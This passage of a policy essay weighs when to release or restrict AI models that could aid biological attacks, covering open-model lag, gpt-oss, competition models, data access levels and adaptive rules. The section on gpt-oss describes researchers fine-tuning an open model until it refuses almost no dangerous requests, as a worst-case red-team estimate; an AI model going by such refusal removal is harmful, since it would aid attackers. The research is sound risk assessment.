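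In the baseline case, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores −1.067, immediate release of open weights with safeguards −1.112, controlled access −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The top two are so close that lowering the penalty for safeguarded open weights from 0.38 to about 0.28 would erase the window's lead, and nobody has measured that penalty.

Commey then scores the policies on 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Safeguarded open weights score best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%. These shares depend on the range Commey allows for each input, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access is best in 7.7% of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32.3% with wider ones. It does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated attackers are slow to find substitutes.

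Nobody in this model learns whether the AI system is dangerous, so the ranking leaves out quasi-option value. The model is more useful for identifying what to measure. Commey says that nobody has yet measured the time each group needs to find a substitute or the number of attackers whom only public release would enable.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A frontier developer can estimate $s$ from how quickly open-weight models have caught up with earlier closed ones. The research institute Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, on an index combining many benchmarks, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months.

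The lag looks longer in cybersecurity. The latest estimate in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, from 16 October 2026, is six to seven months, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the previous version, GLM-5.2, performed about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. When AISI included longer tests, it estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it was released, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

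The answer also depends on how the analyst defines the lag. One method finds the closed model that a given open model matches. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead measures the time between a closed model passing a set score and an open model passing the same score. The post describes a case in which this second method gives a lag of about ten months, although the open model that ended the lag was less than ten months behind the frontier.

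Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many months open models lag behind closed ones in biology. SecureBio compares the two and runs tests from which someone could calculate the lag, including the Virology Capabilities Test. But its published results are scores, and calculating the lag also requires the dates when open models reached the same scores.

The lag in biology could be longer than in other fields if developers of open models leave out biological data, or shorter if outsiders add the data back. For biological design tools there may be no lag, since developers published many of the most advanced ones openly from the start.

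Suppose equivalent open models arrive at a constant average rate, with a mean wait of five months. The chance that one arrives within a year is about 91%, and waiting a year for perfect information is worth about 3.5, less than the 4 from releasing now. If the research took only three months, the chance of one arriving in that time would be about 45%, and waiting would be worth about 7. A developer that expects an equivalent model soon can therefore still gain from waiting if its tests are fast, but one relying on something like the novice trial, whose results came out months after the last session, would need to see the data well before publication.

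### OpenAI's case for publishing gpt-oss

OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), before releasing them the company asked whether attackers could retrain gpt-oss-120b to reach "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. It also asked whether releasing that model would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

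In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They rewarded an open-weight model for complying with dangerous requests until it refused almost none. They then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser, including finding errors that another model had inserted into laboratory protocols.

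The retrained model scored one point higher than o3, OpenAI's closed model, on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge, and lower on the company's three other biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its High capability threshold. The retrained model fell short of human experts at debugging protocols. It performed about as well as o3 on average across four tests that SecureBio ran.

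On most of the tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss. The retrained version scored about the same as Kimi K2 on unwritten knowledge and slightly higher than DeepSeek R1 on protocols. Both versions scored clearly higher than all the other open models on a new troubleshooting test. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add "a small amount of net-new biorisk capabilities" without significantly advancing the frontier, and their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

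Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them and probably overestimated what gpt-oss added. But test scores don't measure how much hardware a model needs, which matters to a lone attacker. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes. The developer of Kimi K3, a newer open model, recommends at least 64 processors. A model that only matches the scores of competing models may still give more people access to the same capabilities if it runs on cheaper equipment.

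OpenAI also tried to make the model weaker at biology by roughly halving some of the biological data in its training. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without that reduction. The reduction therefore seems to have had little effect, unlike the complete exclusion of certain viruses from Evo 2.

### When every release adds a little

That a model adds little to what is already available is a sound reason for one developer to release it, if the other models would exist whatever that developer did. It is a poor rule for all developers to follow, because each release becomes part of what is available when the next developer makes the comparison.

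Suppose ten developers in turn compare their models with the best open model available and then release them, and each release raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by 0.05 percentage points. If the chance starts at 0.1%, it ends at 0.6%, six times as high, even though each developer can truthfully call its own contribution small.

The baseline changed even while OpenAI was testing. SecureBio did not test Kimi K2 or Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking because they came out after it had finished its analysis. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, and Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scores 151.6. In late 2026, Reflection compared its Beam model with Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released that July. A model that passes such a comparison in 2026 can be much more capable than one that passed in 2025.

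OpenAI's first question limits the problem, because "High" is a fixed threshold that does not rise with each release. Developers could also compare a model with a fixed baseline, such as internet search without AI or the open models available on a given date. Zhang warns that such comparisons can mislead, since developers often struggle to establish a shared baseline.

A model that adds little harm may also add little benefit. Suppose existing open models already provide nine tenths of both the benefits and the harms in the release example. Releasing another now would add 0.1 of benefit this year and 0.6 of expected harm, the same ratio as before, so waiting for perfect information would still be better. OpenAI's argument is stronger if most of the model's benefits are new, for example because hospitals can run it on their own computers, while most of its biological abilities are already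 available elsewhere. The comparison of biology scores covers only the biological abilities.

### Why rivals may release too early

So far $s$ has been a fixed number, but other developers choose when to publish, and competition affects their choice. Even a developer with no rivals may publish too soon, as in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because other people bear most of the harm. In the release example, a developer that received the whole first-year gain of 1 but bore only a tenth of the expected harm of 6 would weigh a gain of 1 against a harm of 0.6 and publish at once. Commey notes that private incentives can also favour restriction, because a company that sells hosted access profits from keeping its weights closed.

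Two preprints, neither of them peer-reviewed, model what competition adds. Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, considers two countries racing to build AI that can match people at every cognitive task. The subject is not biology, but the reasoning is general. Deploying the system costs $I$. With probability $\pi$ it is safe and worth $V$, of which the follower gets a share $S$. Otherwise it causes a catastrophe that costs each country $D$. The payoffs to the leader and the follower are

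$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D$$

The damage $D$ from a catastrophe is the same whether a country leads or follows, so it drops out when the country compares the two. A country will therefore want to lead whenever $V$ is above $I/((1-2S)\pi)$, however large $D$ is. Suppose the cost $I$ is 1, the chance of safety $\pi$ is 80%, and the winner takes everything ($S=0$). Each country then deploys once $V$ passes 1.25. If $D$ is 100, deployment is worthwhile only when $V$ passes 26.25, so for values of $V$ between 1.25 and 26.25 both countries race to deploy at an expected loss.

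Tan's result depends on the rival being certain to deploy if the first country does not. The release example shows what happens without that certainty. The gain from publishing now instead of waiting for perfect information is $1-6(1-s)$. If $s$ is 1, the harm term is zero and the developer should publish, as in Tan's race. If $s$ is 0.5, half of the harm still counts and publishing now is worse by 2. In the other preprint, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief scientist defended the end of the company's pledge to pause by saying that unilateral restraint "wouldn't actually help anyone", which amounts to claiming that $s$ is very close to 1.

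Tan adds that a limited disaster, such as an attack with a pathogen made with an open model's help, would not slow the race by itself, since a higher $D$ changes nothing. Making the leader pay for the damage would slow it. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs above imply that the leader's liability must be as large as the catastrophe. Tan's printed formula gives zero in that case, which does not follow from the payoffs. No company could pay for a severe epidemic, so liability could close only part of the gap.

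In Qi's model, two firms improve their systems over time, and the first to release gets a larger share of the market. Each would like to wait but expects the other to release just before it does. In a numerical example where the first to release gets 70% of the market, both firms release at time 0.38, when their systems have reached about 32% of the best possible quality. A firm with no competitors would wait until 2.40, and the best time for society is 2.64, when quality has reached about 93%. More competitors bring the release date forward, and competition shortens the early stages in which firms offer a system to only a few users.

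Qi's formula implies that a mandatory delay would postpone releases without changing the quality of the models, although Qi claims that it would make matters worse. Qi argues that firms would have to freeze their models when they submit them for review, so they would submit earlier to keep their place in the race, and the public would get worse models on the same date. But in the formula, a delay of length $\Delta$ multiplies every firm's payoff by the same discount factor, $e^{-r\Delta}$, where $r$ is the discount rate, whichever date the firm chooses. The firms' best choices therefore stay the same, and they would still submit at 0.38.

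The worry is more plausible if only one firm faces the delay, since it would have to freeze its model sooner to match its rival's release date. Qi accepts that the effect disappears if firms can keep improving their models during the wait, and that the information from a review could outweigh the loss of quality.

Qi also assumes that better models do less harm and that a perfect model does none. That may be true of harm from errors and breakdowns, but a model that is better at biology can give an attacker more help. A rushed, weaker model might then be less dangerous than the one its developer would have finished a year later. The harm from rushing would come from releasing the model before anyone had tested it for misuse.

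In Qi's model, a minimum standard that every firm must meet before release works better than a delay, because a firm gains nothing by hurrying until its model passes. For biological misuse, the standard would have to measure how little a model helps attackers rather than its quality. Qi also notes that firms can release earlier in countries the standard does not cover. If a government's rule stops its own developers but a foreign laboratory publishes an equivalent model within months, $s$ stays high.

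## Rules designed to be changed as evidence arrives

A government that restricts a model today will probably get part of the restriction wrong, because it has to act before the research is finished. The mistake does less damage if later officials can correct it. The theory behind the release example implies four requirements for such a rule. Officials should be able to remove it at a known cost, and they should name the evidence that would lead them to tighten or loosen it. People should be able to learn while it is in force, and everyone should know what happens if nobody renews it.

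### Four tests for a temporary rule

Suppose lifting a one-year hold costs $c$, for hearings, lawsuits and the work of restarting projects. With perfect information, officials lift the hold in the nine cases out of ten where the model is harmless, so waiting is worth $9-0.9c$. Releasing now is worth 4, so the hold is better only if $c$ is below about 5.6, a little over half the benefit of 10 that people gain when officials lift it.

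Officials should say in advance which result would change their decision. Otherwise they can always ask for one more test. In the release example, asking for a second test after the model has passed the first loses about 0.8.

A rule can also change how much people learn. If a year's research has only a 10% chance of settling the question, waiting is worth 3.6, which is less than the value of releasing now. If the rule required the developer to give outside testers access, and this raised the chance to 50%, waiting would be worth 6.

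Finally, officials may never get round to deciding. Let $u$ be the chance of this after the year's research is complete. If the rule then lapses and the developer publishes regardless, the outcome is worth 3 on average. If the rule stays in force, it is worth 0. Waiting is therefore worth

$$9-6u \;\text{ if the rule lapses},\qquad 9-9u \;\text{ if it stays}$$

With a lapse, the hold is better than releasing now if $u$ is below 83%. Without one, $u$ must be below 56%, the same limit as for a hold that might become a permanent ban.

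For a more dangerous model, the rule against publishing should not lapse by default. Once the chance of harm passes one in seven, publishing has a negative expected value, even before counting the benefit of waiting to learn more, so the rule should stay until someone votes to lift it. The best default is whatever officials would choose if they expected to learn nothing more.

### Safeguards that two companies adopted without proof

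In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which it was using for the first time. Its tests of earlier models had ruled out that they could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological or chemical weapon. The company could no longer rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not established that the model could provide such help. Anthropic called the step precautionary and provisional, and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that the model was below the threshold for them.

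The restrictions were narrow. Anthropic added classifiers, separate models that check requests and answers and block those that appear to seek or give help with such weapons. It also made the weights harder to steal. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 the same day without these protections.

OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It added monitors that check conversations about biology, and it can ban accounts. It applied the same designation to the reasoning version of GPT-5 the next month.

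The release example shows why a company might reasonably do this without proof. In that example, hosting a harmful model did 2 units of harm during the year of research, and hosting brought a gain of 0.6. Suppose classifiers halve the harm and block 5% of the benefits. They prevent 1 unit of harm if the model is harmful and lose 0.03 units of benefit whether or not it is, so they are worthwhile if the chance that the model is harmful is above 3%. A permanent ban would need much stronger evidence.

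Hosted safeguards are easy to remove, since a developer can switch off a classifier in a day, but it is harder to specify what evidence would justify removing them. A company that adds protections whenever it cannot rule out danger will add them more often as its models improve, and a later model is seldom less capable than the one that triggered the protections. Anthropic wrote in its November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that the next threshold up was also becoming harder to rule out confidently.

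Neither company appears to have publicly reversed its designation after the novice trial. That is defensible because the trial's result was very imprecise.

But Anthropic has not extended the protections to every model. In October 2025 it released Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, under its lower standard. It also reported that its classifiers blocked far fewer harmless requests than they had at first, which makes them less of a burden to keep.

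The safeguards also produce information, because the developer can see which requests the classifiers block, but outsiders see little of it. Neither company set an expiry date, and a company can drop its own rules at any time, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause.

### Levels of access for dangerous data

Restrictions on data take effect earlier than safeguards on a finished model. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, which sort data by how much it could help an AI model learn dangerous abilities. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

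| Level | Data covered | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | All other biological data | None required |
| 1 | Sequences and structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Access logs, download limits, checks for unusual use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outdoors or escape detection | Proof of identity, hardware keys, hidden marks in the data |
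| 3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and drugs | Approval for each use, secure computing |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known natural forms | Screening of users in advance, the strictest monitoring |

At the two highest levels, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, where they would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way.

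The controls would apply only to new data. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, which would write the rules for all scientists, including those without government grants. Researchers would be guaranteed a deadline for each decision and a right to appeal, because committees at the National Institutes of Health can take months to answer requests for human genetic data and applicants can rarely appeal.

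Restricting files fits the quasi-option value argument well, because the board can release a restricted file later but cannot restrict one that has already been published. The delay to research cannot be recovered, nor can the money spent on secure computing, which is expensive at the scale AI training needs. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared platform so that small laboratories can comply.

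Bloomfield and colleagues also name a finding that would force a revision. The levels assume that a model can learn the most dangerous abilities only with functional data, such as measurements of how a mutation changes a virus's ability to infect cells. Some models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If such models generalised well enough, the strict controls on functional data would protect less, and the board would have to either tighten access to sequences or relax the higher levels. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend experiments that add and remove datasets and measure the effect, but they do not say how large an effect should trigger each change.

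They want the board to revisit the rules regularly and to lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. The levels have no expiry date, so they would stay in force if the board stopped meeting.

The outbreak exemption would have to work quickly. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia author who admires the proposal, raises this issue about the first weeks of the pandemic. Scientists published the virus's genome around 11 January 2020, and WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. An exemption that depended on the declaration would have come almost three weeks after the genome. In the meantime, Level 1 would have allowed managed access, which is slower than an open download but much less restrictive than a ban.

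People disagree about whether anyone can identify the dangerous data. *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast page about the proposal, gives an estimate that it would restrict about 1% of biological data. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, argues that nobody can know in advance which data points to exclude to prevent risky predictions while preserving useful ones. Developers would therefore have to exclude large amounts of data, which the report expects would mostly hinder research.

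The two claims are compatible, because one per cent of all biological data could be most of what a virologist uses. Evo 2 is evidence for both sides, since leaving viruses out of its training data made it less useful to vaccine designers as well as to attackers. Managed access avoids part of this loss, because approved researchers can still train on the data. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, says it is still an open question how broad the controls need to be.

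Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that outsiders can still retrain a model on data already online, as they did with Evo 2. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) also proposes managing access to the models themselves, based on a tool's risk and a user's legitimacy. It notes that managed access gives a basis for overseeing how people use the tool. Developers would then learn how people use a tool while access is restricted, which they could not learn from downloads.

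### Deciding in advance what would trigger a review

The National Academies recommend an "if-then" strategy instead of restricting data. Their report found that existing tools could design simple molecules such as toxins, whose harm would probably be local, but that no tool could design a virus from scratch. The Academies also knew of no dataset that could train such a tool. Training one would require a large amount of data, so the appearance of a suitable dataset would be an early warning.

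The National Academies therefore want the US Department of Defense and the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, to watch both data and models. If researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, officials should test whether models can predict severity or design for it. If a model can predictably generate a new virus that can replicate, they should assess the risk of weapons development. They could run these evaluations in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment.

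The post *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025) praises this approach for relying on things people can observe rather than speculation about future abilities. The approach also avoids much of the difficulty of defining risky data. Officials can watch a dataset without knowing which rows are dangerous, though they would need to know that to restrict only those rows.

This policy is the most explicit about evidence of those discussed here. But in the report's examples, crossing a threshold leads to more evaluation or monitoring. The thresholds are supposed to trigger mitigation as well as assessment, but the recommendation does not specify the mitigation. If officials only study a model that crosses a threshold, its developer can publish the weights in the meantime.

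The wording of a trigger also matters. About six months after the National Academies published their report, researchers announced bacteriophages they had designed with Evo 2 and its predecessor. Sixteen of roughly 300 designs worked, and the viruses replicate. An official who wanted to act could say that the trigger had been met, while one who did not could reply that sixteen successes in 300 is not "predictably" and that the committee did not have in mind viruses that infect only bacteria. A trigger that specified a success rate and a type of virus would have settled the question before anyone had a stake in the answer.

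The strategy restricts nothing until officials act, so it is easy to abandon and cannot become an entrenched ban. By default, developers can continue their work, which is right when the chance of harm is low, as the committee judged it to be in 2025.

### Few rules now and more capacity later

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to AI in general. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to become much better at regulating in case they need to. The published essay rests on four assumptions:

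- there is a real possibility within ten years of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did;
- nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to manage their benefits and risks;
- a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight;
- governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

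A preview version of the essay's website lists a fifth, that the benefits will probably outweigh the risks. Leaving it out does little to weaken Winter and Bullock's argument, because someone who expects the risks to be larger has at least as much reason to want a competent regulator, though they may also want strict rules immediately.

Most of the measures Winter and Bullock propose would produce information. Companies would publish safety policies and report sensitive test results privately to the government, and independent auditors would check both. Employees who reported serious dangers would have legal protection. Governments would also test models themselves, share findings with allies, help companies protect their weights, and pay enough to hire experts. The strategy is "radical" because Winter and Bullock would spend almost unlimited public money on it. They argue that even a 5%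 chance of improving the outcome would justify the expense.

Reporting rules would place only a small burden on companies. Under one that the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, about five companies would each have sent an email every few months. Such rules would also be easy to remove, so entrenchment would do little harm.

Winter and Bullock want agencies, rather than legislatures, to define which models a law covers, because agencies can update definitions faster. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model from a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. The California legislature would have needed to pass a new bill to change the $100 million threshold.

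They also oppose locking in a lack of rules. In 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, so the ban would have been hard to reverse.

The proposal does not settle when a government should use its new capacity. Winter and Bullock say they cannot promise that everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate, and Bullock (2026) repeats this in a shorter version for the newsletter AI Frontiers. One AI Frontiers reader commented that deciding when to exercise the option is the harder problem.

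In the release example, suppose a developer will publish its model this year unless the government stops it, and let $a$ be the chance that well-informed officials agree to act in time. The outcome is worth 4 if they do nothing and 9 if they impose a hold and learn the truth, so the government's capacity is worth $5a$. Spending can improve the information without raising $a$, because a divided legislature can receive an excellent report and still do nothing. If $a$ is zero, the capacity is worth nothing for this release, however much the government spent on it.

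Winter and Bullock suggest that legislators could raise $a$ by passing rules that take effect only when a named trigger occurs. Legislators would then agree on the trigger before they knew whose model would meet it. This seems close to essential for open weights, because under radical optionality developers publish them by default.

### A cap on how fast a technology can grow

A conditional rule can also adjust by degrees. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a company that can raise the level of a technology over time, for example by giving it to more users, but can never lower it. Higher levels bring society larger gains if the technology is good and larger losses if it is bad. People learn which it is both by using the technology and by waiting.

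As in Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 model, the company is more willing to gamble than society is. It also knows at least as much as the regulator. At each date, the regulator works out the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information. That level, $\bar\ell_t$, becomes the cap. The charge that the company faces for choosing level $\ell_t$ is

$$\phi_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } \ell_t\le\bar\ell_t\\ +\infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

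The infinite charge represents a ban. Below the cap, the company pays nothing and may go as slowly as it likes. The regulator can raise the cap after good news but not after bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that no tax or other rule in a very broad class gives society a better worst-case result than the cap. The worst case covers every way the company might be learning and every degree of bias the model allows. If the company knew only what the regulator knows, the regulator could do no better than control the technology directly, and the cap achieves the same result. If the company knows more, it may go slower than the cap allows. On average this cannot make society worse off, because a company more eager than society to expand holds back only for reasons that matter even more to society.

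If the regulator in the release example forbids publication until the model passes the imperfect test, and the developer knows nothing more, society gains 6.9 on average. Now suppose the developer has secretly learned for certain whether the model is harmful, and would bear a tenth of the harm. It will withhold the 20 in every 1,000 models that are dangerous but pass the test, because it would lose 6 by publishing one. Society then gains 8.1 on average. The regulator can therefore count on an average of at least 6.9 without knowing which kind of developer it faces.

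A fee for early publication is less reliable. A fee of 0.5 would stop a developer that bears a tenth of the harm, because it gains 0.4 by publishing now instead of waiting for perfect information. A developer that bears none of the harm gains 1, so it would pay the fee and publish.

The second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive cap is the only rule among those with the worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. The regulator has reason to replace a rule if another would do at least as well for every possible company and better for at least one. The government therefore does not need to bind its successors, which removes one source of entrenchment. But the theorem assumes that the regulator cares only about society's payoff. Officials who fear blame for an outbreak could leave the cap where it is after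 good news.

To apply the cap, a regulator would need to observe the level of the technology at each date and have its own evidence about the danger, but it would not need to know the company's research results or motives. It would still need a starting probability of harm and a value for each outcome, the same figures that nobody can measure well in the release example.

For a hosted model, the level could be the number of users or the abilities the developer has switched on, and an inspector could check both. For open weights, the level goes from zero to its maximum in one upload, so the cap becomes a decision about whether to allow publication. The theoretical model includes only one company, so it leaves out releases by rivals.

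Koh and Sanguanmoo say a speed limit can also give people time to build defences, and that their results still hold if harms become easier to prevent over time. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them, and how to enforce them. They think, in hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because continued scaling had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. For epidemics, however, years without significant harm are much weaker evidence of safety.

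### Review and expiry clauses in existing laws

Several laws and agreements that bear on biological risk already require reviews.

| Law or agreement | Review it requires | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Full evaluation by August 2029, then every four years | The Act continues |
| California's SB 53, on frontier AI | Yearly advice from a state agency on updating definitions, from 2027 | The law continues |
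| 2025 US order on gain-of-function research | Review of the resulting policy at least every four years | The policy continues |
| US controls on dangerous germs and toxins | Review of the list at least every two years | The list continues |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Periodic conferences, with the next due by 2027 | The treaty continues |

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and its code of practice lists help with biological weapons among the risks they must assess. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons.

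The EU Act presumes a model to be especially risky if its training computation exceeds a threshold, which the European Commission can change. This power lasts for five years from August 2024. Unlike a power with a sunset clause, it then renews for another five years unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

No law on AI and biology appears to expire on a set date unless legislators renew it. Leaving out an expiry date would be right for rules on the dangerous models in the release example, but legislators have left it out of rules of every kind, including those that only require companies to publish documents.

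An expiry date can also remove protection. The US Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act authorises programmes that develop vaccines and prepare hospitals for emergencies. Several of its provisions expired in September 2023 because Congress had not renewed them, though nobody had concluded that the country no longer needed them. Expiry dates suit restrictions that officials might forget to lift much better than protective programmes they might forget to fund.

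### Objections to adjustable rules

Companies may not invest if the rules keep changing. Suppose a drug project that depends on a hosted design tool costs 100, and will be worth 150 if access continues and nothing if it ends. The company will invest only if the chance of losing access is below one third. If the regulator has announced that it will withdraw the tool only after a flag from the imperfect test, the chance is 17%, and the company invests. Without an announcement, a company that fears a 40% chance of losing access does not invest.

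The investment problem therefore comes mainly from unpredictable changes. Lori Bennear and Jonathan Wiener, in *Adaptive Regulation* (2019), distinguish rules that an agency reviews and changes at its discretion from rules that adjust automatically when a specified condition is met. Automatic rules are easier for companies to plan around, but they may respond badly to evidence that nobody foresaw. Rules without built-in adjustment can also be unstable, as the EU's late postponement of its high-risk duties showed.

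Agencies also skip or delay reviews. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen found few American health, safety and environmental programmes that had both committed to re-examining a rule and arranged to collect the evidence for doing so. The US government's two-yearly review of dangerous germs and toxins, opened in March 2020, ended with a final rule in December 2024. The rule did loosen the controls by removing three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect livestock.

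One remedy is to let outsiders enforce the timetable. The US Clean Air Act requires a review of the main air-quality standards every five years. The Environmental Protection Agency has often missed the deadline, but anyone can sue it when it does, and courts have ordered it to finish overdue reviews. Developers, patient groups and biosecurity groups could have the same right when a review of an AI restriction is overdue, whether they want the restriction loosened or tightened.

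A trigger may also come too late, since laboratory trials are slow and open-weight models soon catch up with closed ones. But when a closed model crosses a threshold, officials have warning that an open one may cross it within months, and they can act in that time if their tests take weeks.

They can also set the trigger low. This produces more false alarms, but in the release example a false alarm that leads only to a one-year hold loses 1, while missing a dangerous model loses 60. A low trigger could therefore cause nearly 60 unnecessary holds for each dangerous model it caught and still be worthwhile, provided that the year's research gave a clear answer. This argument fails if officials treat the alarm as proof and never lift the hold.

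Temporary rules sometimes become permanent, as the yearly renewals of the American embryo-research ban suggest. Legislators would find it harder to renew a rule out of habit if the law required them to publish the result of the named test before voting. A company whose harmless model was still on hold could then cite a specific result that officials had promised to act on, though legislators might still renew the rule.
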